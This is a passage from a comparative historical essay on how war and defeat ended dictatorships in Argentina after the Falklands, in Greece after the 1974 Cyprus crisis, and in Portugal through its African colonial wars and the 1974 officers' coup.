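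In *Malvinas*, Anaya defended the conflict as a just war and argued that vital national interests such as territorial integrity outlast any particular government. Anaya had an obvious reason to take that view, but it is not absurd, since civilian governments had also claimed the islands for generations. The commanders most likely wanted the islands for their own sake and also hoped that taking them would rescue the regime. That hope may explain some of their haste. It also made them vulnerable, because Argentines who had thought the war worth fighting could still resent the officers for using it to stay in power.

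### Defeat or the economy

There are two main accounts of why the regime ended. The first is that defeat destroyed it. The second is that the economy and the opposition were already forcing the officers out, and defeat only made them leave sooner.

Argentine history gives the economic account some support. David Rock and Suzanne Avellano, whose 1986 essay Mira quotes at length, noted that the handover of 1983 was the country's fourth return to constitutional government in twenty-five years. They attributed the cycle to economic breakdowns that followed balance-of-payments crises. Military or military-controlled governments had given way to elected ones in 1958, 1963 and 1973 without having lost a war. The Proceso lasted longer than any of the three, so its end was not early by Argentine standards. But Rock and Avellano also described the war as the regime's last attempt to recover its authority,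 and thought its failure left the officers no choice but to give up power.

Mira rejects the word "collapse". The war did little physical damage to the Argentine state, and the armed forces quickly replaced the weapons they had lost. Once the generals had identified the men responsible for the defeat, the army went on governing alone. Mira judges that pressure to hand over power was "neither immediate nor intense", which is why more than 500 days passed before the election. Mira thinks the officers would have stayed longer if they had been able to manage the economy.

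Argentina's economy became even worse after the war. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debt, and banks then stopped lending to most of Latin America. Argentina already owed about 40 billion dollars. The junta would have faced strikes and demands for elections even if it had not lost the war.

But the economic account does not easily explain the events of December 1981. The country was in severe recession and the parties had united against the government, yet the junta replaced Viola with another general and set no date for elections. Six months later, after the surrender, it dismissed another president under similar economic conditions. This time the services split, and within two weeks the army promised elections. The comparison is imperfect because the opposition had grown stronger in between, but it suggests that the economic crisis was enough to remove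 a leader and that the defeat led the military to give up power.

In March 1982 the armed forces had not yet committed themselves to a free election, so it is an exaggeration to say that they were already leaving power. Viola had talked about a political opening, and Galtieri's government was preparing rules under which parties could operate. But Galtieri had remarked as army commander that the ballot boxes were well put away. In February 1982 he entertained thousands of guests, many of them provincial politicians, at a barbecue in La Pampa that observers took as the start of a campaign to build his own party. These signs suggest that the government was trying to control or postpone the transition. The political scientist Daniel Treisman counts the Falklands among the mistakes by which rulers have lost control of a transition.

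### If Argentina had won or withdrawn

Argentina's neighbours give some idea of what might have happened without the war. Military governments in Uruguay and Brazil faced the same debt crisis and growing opposition, and both handed over to civilians in 1985. Chile's survived a deep recession and large protests and lasted until 1990. The Argentine officers were more divided than the Chileans and had worse economic results than the Brazilians, so without a war they would probably have left office in the mid-1980s. By this estimate, defeat shortened military rule by a year or two, perhaps more.

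Victory might have delayed the regime's fall considerably. Galtieri could have dismissed rivals, built his party and run for president as the man who had recovered the islands. His opponents would have found it hard to attack him for a while, as the crowds of April had shown. But Argentina would have had to garrison the islands against a British counter-attack, probably under sanctions, and its creditors would still have stopped lending in August. Victory therefore seems more likely to have kept the regime in power for a few more years than until 1989. The commission's view that a victorious government could have overcome the economic crisis looks optimistic.

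The effect of a negotiated withdrawal is harder to judge. In mid-May Britain proposed that both sides withdraw while a United Nations administrator governed the islands and talks continued. The junta could have presented this as progress, since Britain would have temporarily given up direct administration. Argentina would have avoided a surrender, and both sides would have avoided most of the later deaths. But Galtieri had promised the crowds much more, and the commission noted that his promises had limited the government's freedom to negotiate. Officers who felt cheated of the islands might have removed him for accepting such terms. Even so, the army would have avoided public humiliation, and the junta would have had more bargaining power in its talks with the political parties.

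### Why the officers could not secure immunity

Defeat most clearly affected the terms on which the junta left power. Mira points out that military governments elsewhere in the Southern Cone left through agreements with the civilians who would replace them. Brazil's officers kept their 1979 amnesty. Uruguay's commanders reached an understanding with party leaders in 1984, and two years later parliament passed a law protecting the commanders from prosecution. In Argentina, the parties would not negotiate openly with officers whom the war had discredited. Once elections were certain, the parties also had less need to act together, and the Multipartidaria broke up into rival campaigns, which left the junta without a single opponent to make a deal with.

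Akdağ observes that the regime had founded no party and written no constitution through which it could set conditions for its departure, and contrasts this with Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The contrast is clearest with Chile, where General Pinochet's 1980 constitution shaped the transition and later politics. It is weaker with Uruguay, where voters rejected the military's draft constitution that same year. Uruguay's officers still secured a deal on their departure, which suggests that an army with its reputation intact can do so without a constitution.

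The Argentine officers tried to find a partner in secret. During the campaign Alfonsín accused the military and Peronist union leaders of having made a pact, but produced no proof. Mira maintains that the military and the Peronists agreed to exchange impunity for a governable country, and that unnamed witnesses have since confirmed it. The officers had good reason to choose the Peronists, who had won every presidential election in which they had been free to compete. The Peronist candidate, Luder, also argued that the courts could not undo the effects of the self-amnesty even if a new congress repealed it, while Alfonsín promised to annul it. Alfonsín was one of the few prominent politicians who had kept their distance from the war, which helped him after the defeat.

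Defeat in the Falklands weakened the officers' position and left them dependent on a single candidate, Luder. The bargain failed because he lost the election. If he had won, most of the officers might well have kept their immunity despite the military defeat.

The scale of the military's crimes made it hard to win support for an amnesty. Thousands of families were asking where their relatives were, and the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, whose children had disappeared, had been demonstrating since 1977. Before the surrender in June 1982, fear and censorship had kept the disappearances out of most newspapers. Afterwards editors became bolder, and reports of unmarked graves appeared while the junta was trying to persuade the political parties not to pursue the matter. Chile and Uruguay had victims too, but their officers still had enough authority to make politicians cautious.

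### Two sets of trials

Congress annulled the self-amnesty in December 1983. By then Alfonsín had ordered the prosecution of the nine commanders from the first three juntas. In December 1985 a civilian court sentenced General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera to life in prison for human rights crimes and gave three others shorter terms. It acquitted the remaining four, including the three commanders who had taken Argentina to war.

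The three members of the wartime junta faced a separate trial for their conduct of the war before the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the highest military court, which convicted them in 1986. A civilian appeals court changed the sentences two years later.

| Commander | Human rights trial, 1985 | Military court on the war, 1986 | Appeal on the war, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galtieri (army) | Acquitted | 12 years | 12 years |
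| Anaya (navy) | Acquitted | 14 years | 12 years |
| Lami Dozo (air force) | Acquitted | 8 years | 12 years |

The armed forces accepted the punishment of the commanders who had lost the war much more readily than prosecutions for repression, which threatened hundreds of serving officers. In 1986, under military pressure, Congress set a deadline for new human rights cases. Army units mutinied at Easter 1987, and Congress then exempted from prosecution most officers who could plead that they had followed orders. In 1989 President Carlos Menem pardoned Galtieri, Anaya and Lami Dozo for their conduct of the war, and in 1990 he pardoned Videla and Massera for their human rights crimes. The defeated army no longer controlled the government, but it was still strong enough to win from elected presidents much of the protection it had failed to obtain in 1983.

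That protection lasted until 2005, when the Supreme Court struck down the two laws and prosecutions resumed. Bignone, who had signed the self-amnesty, received the first of several long sentences in 2010. A judge had ordered Galtieri's arrest in 2002 over the disappearance of guerrillas, but Galtieri died under house arrest in January 2003, before he could face a second trial.

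## Greece, July 1974: the junta and the Cyprus crisis

The Greek junta gave up power three days after Turkish troops landed on Cyprus. Greece had lost much less by then than Argentina had when it surrendered, yet Argentina's officers stayed in government for another eighteen months. The Greek junta fell so quickly more because of how its officers had divided power among themselves than because of the fighting.

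### Colonels over generals

The junta took power in April 1967, when factions of middle-ranking officers, from captains to colonels, revolted against the army's hierarchy and acted without their senior commanders. *“Corrective Intervention” versus “Unfinished Revolution”* (Tzortzis, 2022), a comparison of military rule in Greece and Turkey, cites a journalist who counted fourteen factions. King Constantine had felt safe because the generals were loyal to him, but he admitted decades later that soldiers obey their captains, whatever a general commands. The new rulers repeatedly purged the officer corps, and NATO officials worried that this was damaging Greece's ability to fight.

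Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos came to dominate the government but relied on Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of the military police, to control the army. In 1973 Papadopoulos tried to turn the dictatorship into a supervised democracy. He abolished the monarchy, became president and kept control of defence and internal security under a new constitution. In the autumn he appointed a civilian prime minister, Spyros Markezinis, who began preparing elections for 1974.

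Tzortzis asks why Greek officers wrecked Papadopoulos's plan, which would have given the army a permanent place in politics. Turkish generals, who had taken power as a united command, carried out a similar plan ten years later, and their 1982 constitution protected the army as an institution. Many Greek officers thought that Papadopoulos's constitution protected only him, and hardliners stood to lose promotions, pay and government posts if civilians returned. According to Time's *The Military Ousts Papadopoulos*, he had also lost military support by abolishing the monarchy and removing soldiers from his cabinet. He tried twice to move Ioannidis to a harmless post, but Ioannidis refused both times.

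In November 1973 students occupied the Athens Polytechnic and broadcast appeals to overthrow the regime. Papadopoulos sent in troops and tanks. At least 34 people died, according to the historian Richard Clogg, quoted in Treisman's *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020). On 25 November Ioannidis overthrew Papadopoulos. Tzortzis finds that the plotters had set their timetable before the uprising. The unrest still made their task easier, because it reminded many officers of the civil war of the 1940s and discredited the promise of an orderly return to elections.

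General Phaedon Gizikis became president and a civilian lawyer became prime minister. Ioannidis took no government office but gave the orders from the military police, although as a brigadier he was formally junior to all the service chiefs.

### From the coup in Cyprus to Karamanlis's return

Cyprus had been independent since 1960, under a treaty that made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of its constitution. The junta wanted Cyprus to unite with Greece, but the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, had put this off. Greek officers commanded the Cypriot National Guard. According to a London *Times* correspondent whose reporting Treisman reproduces, Ioannidis and his inner circle decided on 6 July to have the Guard kill Makarios. Ioannidis assured other officers that there would be no consequences if they did the job "quickly and neatly".

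The Guard launched the coup on 15 July. Makarios escaped, and the plotters replaced him as president with Nikos Sampson, a gunman whom Turkish Cypriots feared. Ioannidis had told very few people about the plan. A former speaker of the Cypriot parliament, commenting on 58 newly released documents, said that even the Greek intelligence service did not know the exact timing (*1974 coup files declassified, Omirou calls for full disclosure*, Cyprus Mail, 2024).

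On 16 July Ioannidis told an American diplomat that his hasty decision "might have been stupid", though he may not have meant it. Three days later the American envoy Joseph Sisco asked the Greek leaders what they would offer to restart talks with Turkey. Ioannidis left the meeting after fifteen minutes.

Turkish troops landed near Kyrenia, on the north coast of Cyprus, on the morning of 20 July. Ioannidis ordered a general mobilization, calling up reservists for war. Clogg calls the result a shambles, and another historian, Thomas Gallant, writes that "nothing happened". According to C. M. Woodhouse, the chiefs of staff agreed that afternoon that war with Turkey was impossible and told Gizikis so.

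Ioannidis ordered an attack on Turkey anyway. On the morning of 21 July his aide told the military chiefs that it would be on all fronts, in Cyprus and across the land border in Thrace. The head of the army, Andreas Galatsanos, replied that he was ready for defence but not for aggression. The head of the air force, Alexandros Papanikolaou, said that his men would do their duty but that an air attack would be unwise and would decide nothing.

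Ioannidis also wanted six Phantom jets to fly from Crete to Cyprus at once. The Greek strategic studies institute ELISME reports, in *O syschetismos oplikon systimaton Elladas Tourkias to 1974*, that six Phantoms moved to Crete only at 11 a.m. on 22 July, 52 hours after the landing. One caught fire on the runway. The others had no suitable bombs, so naval officers took some from an American store on the island without permission. A ceasefire was due at 4 p.m. that day. If both accounts are right, the aircraft were not yet on Crete when Ioannidis ordered them into battle.

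On 23 July Gizikis and the four chiefs called in politicians from before the dictatorship. Makris's (1999) comparison of armies in southern Europe's transitions, *Ο ρόλος του στρατού στη δημοκρατική μετάβαση/σταθεροποίηση της Νότιας Ευρώπης*, reports that the meeting first chose Panagiotis Kanellopoulos, the prime minister whom the colonels had deposed, and the centrist Georgios Mavros to form a government. While the two were away discussing a cabinet, the generals, Gizikis and the former foreign minister Evangelos Averoff decided instead to send for Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister living in Paris.

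State radio announced the handover at 7:03 that evening. The political historian Zinovia Lialiouti describes the crowds that followed as the largest in Athens since the German withdrawal of 1944. Karamanlis landed in the early hours of 24 July and took office almost immediately. His government freed political prisoners and recognized Makarios as president of Cyprus, as Efty (1974) reported for the Associated Press that day.

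### A defeat the generals foresaw

Battlefield failure only partly explains the regime's fall, because the army in Greece had not fought, although Greek soldiers stationed on Cyprus had. The Turkish landing created the crisis, and the generals responded as they did because they expected to lose a wider war.

The mobilization mattered because it made the army's poor condition hard to hide. Field commanders already knew about it, and now ordinary citizens called up as reservists could see it too. After seven years of purges, the officer corps had been chosen partly for loyalty to the regime. Military rule itself therefore probably caused some of the weakness that made war impossible in 1974, although any Greek government would have struggled with equipment shortages and the distance to Cyprus.

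Turkey attacked again on 14 August and took most of the territory it still holds. Karamanlis did not go to war either. He withdrew Greece from NATO's military command, and a cable in the Ford Library records a Greek official saying that the country wanted to free itself from its obligations to the alliance. In November Karamanlis won an election with 54 percent of the vote. Turkey had taken far more territory in August than in July, but this did his government no visible harm because he was not to blame for the war. If land lost were the measure of defeat, his government would have been more likely to fall than the junta.

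### How the chiefs took back command

Makris calls the events of 23 July a conspiracy of generals. The generals plotted in secret but did not stage a coup, because they were already the lawful commanders and only had to stop obeying a brigadier.

Senior commanders had not moved against Ioannidis earlier because his power came from the military police and younger officers in the units, whose support was enough to detect a plot or carry out a coup. An attack on Turkey, however, needed the whole chain of command, including the air force and navy. When Ioannidis ordered one, he depended on the commanders whose authority he had bypassed for months, and their refusal left him with no policy.

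The chiefs may also have been under pressure from subordinates. According to press reports that week, Lieutenant General Ioannis Davos, who commanded the army corps in the north, had threatened a coup unless the junta gave way to politicians. Athens denied an earlier rumour that he had already launched one. If the threat was real, the army was closer to a split than the orderly meeting in Gizikis's office suggests.

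The sequence fits a loss of officer cohesion better than the other mechanisms. The chiefs had refused the order to attack two days before the celebrations in Athens, so crowds did not force them to act. The president's office attributed the handover to the "critical national situation", according to Dawn's *Greek junta collapses* (1974), and did not mention public opinion. Blame also played a part, since the chiefs could truthfully say that Ioannidis had caused the war. But blame alone would have led the officers to put another general at the head of the same regime, as they had when they removed Papadopoulos eight months earlier. This time, whoever governed next would face an unresolved confrontation with Turkey, and the generals had good reason to want someone else to handle it.

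### The Cyprus File

Much of what is known about these discussions comes from participants with reputations to defend. General Grigorios Bonanos, the commander of the armed forces, published his memoir, *The Truth*, in 1986, the year parliament opened an inquiry. The inquiry's record, the Cyprus File, contains evidence from 86 witnesses and runs to nearly 21,000 pages, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus File on Greece's parliamentary website, insights into 1974 coup* (2023). Most of the witnesses were officers.

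*Yunan Meclisi Araştırma Komisyonu Raporlarına Göre Yunanistan’ın 1974 Kıbrıs Barış Harekâtı’ndaki Hataları* (Başak, 2025) is the fullest recent guide to the File. Başak works at a Turkish military university, calls the invasion a peace operation and has a national case to argue. The article is therefore more reliable on what Greek officers said about one another than on who was right in Cyprus.

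The committee found that Greece's plans for defending the island were incomplete and unrealistic. A 1968 plan called for eighteen warplanes on Crete and a submarine off Cyprus, but the submarine needed 40 to 56 hours to get there. If it had left Crete when the Turkish landing began, it would have arrived between late on 21 July and an hour before the ceasefire. The navy did send a submarine towards Cyprus twice but turned it back both times, its captain told the journalist Alexis Papachelas for the book *A dark room*.

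The accounts conflict over how united the chiefs were. Woodhouse writes that all four agreed on 20 July that war was impossible. The journalist Laurence Stern, whose account Treisman also quotes, dates the revolt to the following morning, when Ioannidis's aide delivered the order to attack. In the File, the heads of the navy and air force argue with the chief of the general staff over whether to intervene in Cyprus, and submarines and jets receive contradictory orders. These versions are compatible if the chiefs all opposed a general war but disagreed about sending help to the island. A recording of the 20 July war council survives, with the voices of Ioannidis and Bonanos, and it is better evidence than any memoir.

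The accounts also conflict over intelligence. The committee attributed the commanders' passivity partly to faulty information, yet it also heard that Greek intelligence officers on Cyprus had been reporting unusual Turkish activity since the night of 18 July. The leaders in Athens dismissed these accurate warnings because they decided that Turkey was exercising or bluffing and that the Western powers would never let it invade.

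The committee's boldest conclusion was that Turkey could not have invaded if Greece had kept the large force it withdrew from Cyprus after a crisis in 1967. This is hard to test, and it suits the commanders of 1974 because it places the decisive error seven years earlier. There were also political motives behind the inquiry. Andreas Papandreou's socialist government extended it to cover August 1974, when Karamanlis was in charge, over the objections of Karamanlis's party. The transcript in the Hellenic Parliament's *Φάκελος Κύπρου* (2019) also has small gaps in the first eleven sessions, which were reconstructed from old cassettes that had deteriorated in places.

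### How Treisman coded the case

Treisman's appendix sets out steps for deciding whether a ruler's mistake caused a transition. He defines a mistake as an act or omission that was not the ruler's best option and that made the ruler more likely to have to give up or share power. The coder rates the evidence from 1 (very probably no) to 5 (very probably yes). For any mistake rated 4 or 5, the coder must say what the ruler could have done instead. The coder also checks whether that alternative would require rewriting earlier history and whether the mistake came within three years of the transition.

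| Possible explanation of Greece's transition | Rating |
|---|---|
| An elite gave up power to prevent a social revolution | 1 |
| The rulers expected to gain votes | 1 |
| The rulers wanted citizens to fight for the regime | 2 |
| The rulers wanted to reduce patronage | 1 |
| Rival groups compromised after a long struggle | 1 |
| Mistake: excessive repression at the Polytechnic | 3 |
| Mistake: the coup in Cyprus and mobilization against Turkey | 5 |
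| Mistake: alienating the army by ordering an attack | 5 |

The low ratings are convincing. The junta had no party and no plan for elections, and Karamanlis made no pact with other political leaders. The Polytechnic uprising gets only a 3 because, although the killings turned people against the regime, they led at first to a harsher ruler.

The two top ratings are less independent than they look, since Ioannidis would not have ordered an attack on Turkey if he had not first provoked an invasion. Of Treisman's two proposed alternatives, leaving Makarios alone is the stronger, because it would have prevented the July crisis. Treisman also suggests that Ioannidis should have agreed on a response with the generals. But any plan they accepted would have left Turkish troops on Cyprus, and they might then have dismissed him for it. Treisman allows for this by saying that an agreement would have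 improved the regime's odds, even if it did not improve Ioannidis's own.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how foolish Ioannidis's risk was. Turkey had threatened to invade in 1964 and 1967 but held back under American pressure, so he had some reason to expect a bluff. But in 1967 Greece had avoided war by withdrawing troops, and Ioannidis ignored an American offer of help the day before the landing. The risk was foolish even given what he knew then. Treisman had a second person code fourteen other randomly chosen cases, and the two agreed on foreign policy failures in 79 percent of them and on alienating the army in 86 percent. This agreement is reassuring about the coding rules, though two coders who read the same histories will repeat any errors in them.

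### Was the junta already failing?

The regime was arguably finished before July. It had no important civilian allies, the economy was deteriorating, and the American ambassador wrote in February 1974 that the armed forces had become a symbol of "repression, tyranny, and disarray". Clogg thinks Ioannidis attacked Makarios because he was desperate for a nationalist triumph. If so, the regime's weakness helped to cause the war, and the war was not the only cause of the regime's fall.

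Still, weak dictatorships can last. Tzortzis cites a historian who found no open act of opposition during Ioannidis's eight months in power, and Markezinis believed that Ioannidis meant to stay for thirty years. The regime had also survived a failed naval mutiny in May 1973 and the Polytechnic uprising, after which the officers changed leaders and tightened control. Tzortzis concludes that in the autumn of 1973 the officer corps was far from accepting a permanent return to the barracks, and nothing suggests that it changed its mind before the Turkish landing. Another coup from inside the army was quite likely within a year or two, but without the Cyprus crisis a transfer to civilians in July 1974 was unlikely.

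### Why the army kept its standing

The army fared better after the dictatorship than the men who had led the regime. In 1975 a court sentenced Papadopoulos and two of his colleagues to death for the 1967 coup, and the government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment. Ioannidis also received a life sentence. Other trials dealt with the Polytechnic killings and with torture by the military police. Prosecutors could treat all these crimes as the work of a faction, because the colonels had seized power without the generals' knowledge and the generals had ended the regime. Argentina's commanders could not blame a faction, because their whole chain of command had organized the repression.

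Civilians also needed the army while Turkish troops were on Cyprus, as the argument about foreign threats would predict.

Not all officers accepted the new order willingly. Klapsis (2011), in *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, notes that many supporters of the old regime were still in the armed forces. Karamanlis kept Gizikis as president for the first months and put Averoff, whom the officers trusted, in charge of defence. According to Makris, by late October Karamanlis had overcome resistance from Ioannidis's followers and from Bonanos and Galatsanos, two of the chiefs who had called him in. In February 1975 the government foiled a plot by junta loyalists and purged the army. Davos became head of the army and later of the general staff.

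Karamanlis also protected the army from prosecution over Cyprus. In March 1975 the defence and justice ministries had set up a commission to find and punish those responsible for the failures there. In October he told parliament he was closing the matter because pursuing it could endanger the army's unity and the country's internal security. Opposition members accused him of hiding the guilty. Greek courts punished the junta for seizing power and for its violence at home, but never tried anyone for the coup in Cyprus.

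## Portugal, 1961–74: an army that turned on its government

Civilians led Portugal's dictatorship, first António de Oliveira Salazar and then, from 1968, Marcelo Caetano. Its fall therefore shows how an unwinnable war can turn an army against its government, rather than how military rule ends.

Olivas Osuna's *Civilian Control of the Military in Portugal and Spain* describes a dictatorship led by civilians in which officers kept crucial posts in government and administration. The military also had a veto over war policy. *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982* (Rato, 2000) reports that senior commanders accepted Caetano as Salazar's successor on condition that he left defence policy alone and did not propose a federation with the colonies. When Caetano once suggested that he would change colonial policy if voters wanted it, President Américo Tomás, an admiral, replied that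 the armed forces would then intervene. The captains and majors who rebelled in 1974 were therefore defying their own generals as well as Caetano.

### Three wars at once

Portugal fought different enemies in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique, with different results. The table gives common estimates of strength and losses.

| Colony | War began | Portuguese forces | Guerrillas | Portuguese dead | Position in early 1974 |
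|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | February 1961 | 79,000 | 27,000 | 2,671 | Stable |
| Guinea | January 1963 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 2,069 | Worst of the three |
| Mozambique | September 1964 | 50,000 (in 1970) | 15,000–20,000 | 1,794 | Deteriorating |

The numbers are rough. The deaths add up to about 6,500, while estimates for the whole war are usually between 8,000 and 9,000, probably because some counts leave out accidents and disease. Even so, the death rate among troops was about twice as high in Guinea as in Angola.

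By 1973 the army had stabilized the military situation in Angola. Three rival movements opposed it, and oil, coffee and diamonds were making the colony rich. The historian Kenneth Maxwell reported in The New York Review of Books in April 1975 that people called the conflict "the war of the high-rises" because of the kickbacks that went into Lisbon property.

Portugal's military position in Mozambique was also getting worse. In 1970 General Kaúlza de Arriaga sent 35,000 men against the northern bases of FRELIMO, the independence movement, and they destroyed most of the camps they found. But four years later FRELIMO was operating in strength in five districts, from the Tanzanian border to the centre of the country.

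Guinea was the smallest of the three colonies and had little economic value. Norrie MacQueen's *Portugal's First Domino* (1999) explains that Portugal fought for it anyway in order to keep Angola and Mozambique. The government held that Portugal and its colonies were one indivisible state, so that giving way in one territory would lead to the loss of the rest. It therefore could not withdraw from Guinea, where its military position was weakest, without expecting to lose even the colony where it was strongest.

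Portuguese aircraft had flown over Guinea with little opposition until 25 March 1973, when PAIGC guerrillas shot down a jet with a Soviet shoulder-fired missile. By 6 April they had destroyed four more aircraft. Matos and Hurley, in *A arma que mudou a guerra*, measured the effect from the air force's own situation reports. Air operations fell by 57 percent in the second week of April, then recovered by the end of the month as pilots learned to fly outside the missile's range. From August the air force flew more attack missions than it had before the missiles arrived. But transport flights, which scattered army posts depended on for supplies, never returned to their earlier level. When the PAIGC attacked the border garrisons of Guidage and Guileje in May, helicopters could not land to collect the wounded.

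On 22 May 1973 General António de Spínola, the governor and commander in Guinea, asked Lisbon for reinforcements. He wrote that he wanted them less to win than to put off a collapse. General Francisco Costa Gomes, the chief of the armed forces, flew out in June, and the local commanders recommended giving up border posts and holding an inner stronghold until politicians could find a settlement. Costa Gomes agreed to the withdrawal but had no reinforcements to offer. Spínola asked the government to replace him, and his successor arrived in September. That month the PAIGC declared Guinea-Bissau independent. MacQueen points out in *Belated Decolonization and UN Politics against the Backdrop of the Cold War* that the declaration put Portugal's NATO allies in an awkward position.

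### How near defeat was

Historians disagree about how close Portugal was to losing. Rato considers the war in Guinea effectively lost by 1973. Matos and Hurley describe a force that had adapted after a severe shock and a government that meant to go on fighting. In March 1974 Portugal signed an agreement to borrow 150 million rand from South Africa for artillery, anti-aircraft systems and Mirage fighters. The new commander in Guinea, General José Bettencourt Rodrigues, wrote to the defence minister that he hoped to use the equipment in the next campaigning season.

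Later that month the foreign minister secretly sent a diplomat to London to offer the PAIGC independence, with no date set, in the hope of a ceasefire. Matos and Hurley conclude that Caetano was probably playing for time until the weapons arrived, though they allow that the regime may simply have run out of ideas. The coup prevented a second meeting planned for May, so nobody can be sure how far he would have gone.

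There was a similar argument over Mozambique. *Guerrilla War in Portuguese Africa*, an assessment of the fighting there up to April 1974, observed that people had long disputed the state of all three wars and that the coup had changed the debate most over Mozambique. Later judgments call for caution because, once Portugal had left Africa, it was easy to assume that its military position had been poor.

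On this evidence, Portugal in April 1974 was in a stalemate in Angola and Mozambique, with the stronger position in Angola, and was slowly losing in Guinea. It was not about to surrender in any of its colonies. A stalemate like this affects an army differently from a defeat. Argentina's surrender in 1982 forced its generals to decide within days what to do about Galtieri. Nothing forced Caetano to decide anything, because he could always find the men and money for another year of war, which for an officer in his thirties meant another posting to Africa.

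### An army short of officers

Money was less of a constraint than Portugal's military spending suggested. Official military spending was about 7 percent of national income, a larger share than in the United States, and Maxwell thought the true figure was higher. But the colonies earned Portugal foreign currency, as much as 5 percent of national income in 1973. Part of this was a hidden subsidy. South Africa paid for the labour of Mozambican miners in gold, which it shipped to Lisbon at the official price of about $42 an ounce when the market price had risen to nearly $200.

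Portugal had much more trouble finding officers. Its armed forces had grown from 79,000 in 1961 to 217,000 in 1974, according to Balagan's *Portuguese Order of Battle during the Portuguese Colonial War*, a military history website. According to Maxwell, only Israel and the two Vietnams had more men under arms in proportion to population. Few young men wanted a military career, and by 1974 cadets filled only a fifth of the places at the military academy. Regular captains and majors were sent back to Africa repeatedly, usually for two years at a time, and many spent more of their careers there than at home. Conscripts with a secondary or university education, known as *milicianos*, took over most of the junior commands in the field.

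The regulars strongly resented Lisbon. Ministers chose generals for their political reliability and found them well-paid seats on company boards, while staff officers stayed out of combat and often appeared at their desks only in the late afternoon. Officers below the rank of lieutenant colonel also tended to come from humbler homes than those above it, because the academy had opened to provincial families in the late 1940s and offered free tuition and a salary from 1958.

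The regulars also feared being blamed if the wars ended in defeat. When India seized Goa and Portugal's other enclaves there in 1961, Salazar's government blamed the commander, General Vassalo e Silva, and some of his officers. Rato writes that in the army's memory "India" came to mean betrayal by politicians. By 1973 officers in Guinea suspected that Caetano was preparing to do the same to them. Officers in the Argentine and Greek juntas tried to blame one of their own leaders for a war, but Portuguese officers expected civilians to blame the army, which gave them good reason to act before a defeat.

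### From petitions to tanks

In June 1973 a Congress of Combatants met in Porto, with the government's encouragement, to demand that Portugal keep its whole empire. Officers serving in Guinea objected by telegram. Military regulations forbade collective protests, so two of the army's most decorated soldiers signed it for the rest. Maxwell reports that 400 combat officers petitioned against the congress.

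The government then gave the regulars a second grievance. Decree-Law 353/73 allowed former *milicianos* to join the permanent officer corps after two semesters at the academy, where ordinary cadets spent four years, and counted their earlier service towards seniority. The purpose was reasonable, since the army needed experienced officers and *milicianos* who had already gone through the academy had lost credit for years in the field. But former conscripts could now gain promotion ahead of captains who had started as cadets. Former *milicianos* were angry when the former cadets called them incompetent.

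About 150 officers met near Évora on 9 September to draw up a petition against the decree. The government eventually withdrew the decree and raised officers' pay, but by then the officers were also meeting for other purposes. According to Maxwell, the organizers decided on 1 December to overthrow the regime. Their group became the Armed Forces Movement (MFA, from its Portuguese initials). One committee planned the operation and another wrote a political programme.

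Several generals were also scheming, with different aims. Kaúlza de Arriaga wanted to fight harder, Spínola wanted a federation of Portugal and its African territories, and Costa Gomes spoke vaguely of a political solution. In January 1974 the government made Spínola, its best-known critic, deputy chief of the armed forces, which gave him a platform. In February he published *Portugal and the Future*, in which he argued that the wars had no military solution. The captains already believed this, but the book let officers who would have hesitated to join a conspiracy of captains tell themselves that they agreed with a general. Tomás and the hardliners demanded that Caetano dismiss both Spínola and Costa Gomes, who had approved publication.

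The final weeks went quickly:

- On 5 March, 200 officers met at Cascais, near Lisbon, and adopted a document that linked an end to the wars with democracy and economic development at home.
- On 14 March Caetano summoned the generals to a public display of loyalty, then dismissed Spínola and Costa Gomes. Many captains took the ceremony as a humiliation and concluded that their superiors would not defend the army.
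- On 16 March an infantry regiment from Caldas da Rainha set out for Lisbon in a premature rising. No other units joined it, and it turned back.
- On 25 April the MFA took control of Lisbon within a day.

Maxwell puts the movement's membership at under 200 of about 1,600 middle-ranking regular officers, although the network that carried out the coup was larger. Its organizers divided the network into cells, a method they had learned from FRELIMO. The coup succeeded because hardly any unit fought for the government. Much depended on what each officer expected the others to do, as in the coordination game between military factions. The rebels from Caldas had found themselves alone in March, but in April the loyal commanders could not count on anybody. Crowds helped by surrounding the armoured vehicles and greeting even loyal troops as liberators.

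Caetano surrendered to Spínola so that power would not, as he put it, fall into the streets. Spínola had known of the plot for months but had taken no part in the fighting. Most of the MFA's coordinating committee preferred Costa Gomes as leader. They accepted Spínola because his book had made him famous and because they needed the paratroops, the marines and his old cavalry regiment at least to stand aside.

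### Career grievance or political conviction

Rato writes that the first organizers were defending their professional interests and values and had no revolutionary aims. Manuel (2010), in *Portuguese Exceptionalism and the Return to Europe*, agrees that the movement began mainly with the decree, and adds that officers came to see a change of regime as the only way to repeal it. Douglas Porch's 1977 history of the Portuguese army in the revolution also puts professional discontent first.

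Maxwell quotes one officer who said that in Africa they realized that Portugal was itself "part of the third world", because each new draft of conscripts came from poor and often illiterate villages. Another felt that there was "very little difference between a FRELIMO officer and ourselves". A third called his conversations with prisoners a political initiation. Some officers had encountered the ideas of Amílcar Cabral, the PAIGC's founder, who believed that educated people from the lower middle class could lead a revolution. This had an obvious appeal for young officers from that class.

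These recollections are not fully reliable, because the officers gave them after they had won, when a story of political awakening did them more credit than a dispute over promotion. Maxwell also spoke to the politically active minority, not to the many officers who merely let the coup happen. But some of the testimony goes against the speaker's interest. Major Ernesto Melo Antunes, later one of the MFA's main political thinkers, at first refused to join the protest because he thought it "a reactionary cooperative in defense of privilege". He changed his mind after the petition against the Porto congress. His early contempt and later membership are good evidence that the group began with career grievances and later took on other purposes as well.

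The order of events in 1973 also complicates the career explanation. Rato dates the decree to 13 July, a month after the congress, while Maxwell places it in June. If Rato's more exact date is right, officers were protesting about the war before they had any quarrel over seniority. Captain Vasco Lourenço, one of the movement's first activists, also traced its origins to the congress. But that protest was partly about the army's own interests, since the officers feared being blamed for a lost war.

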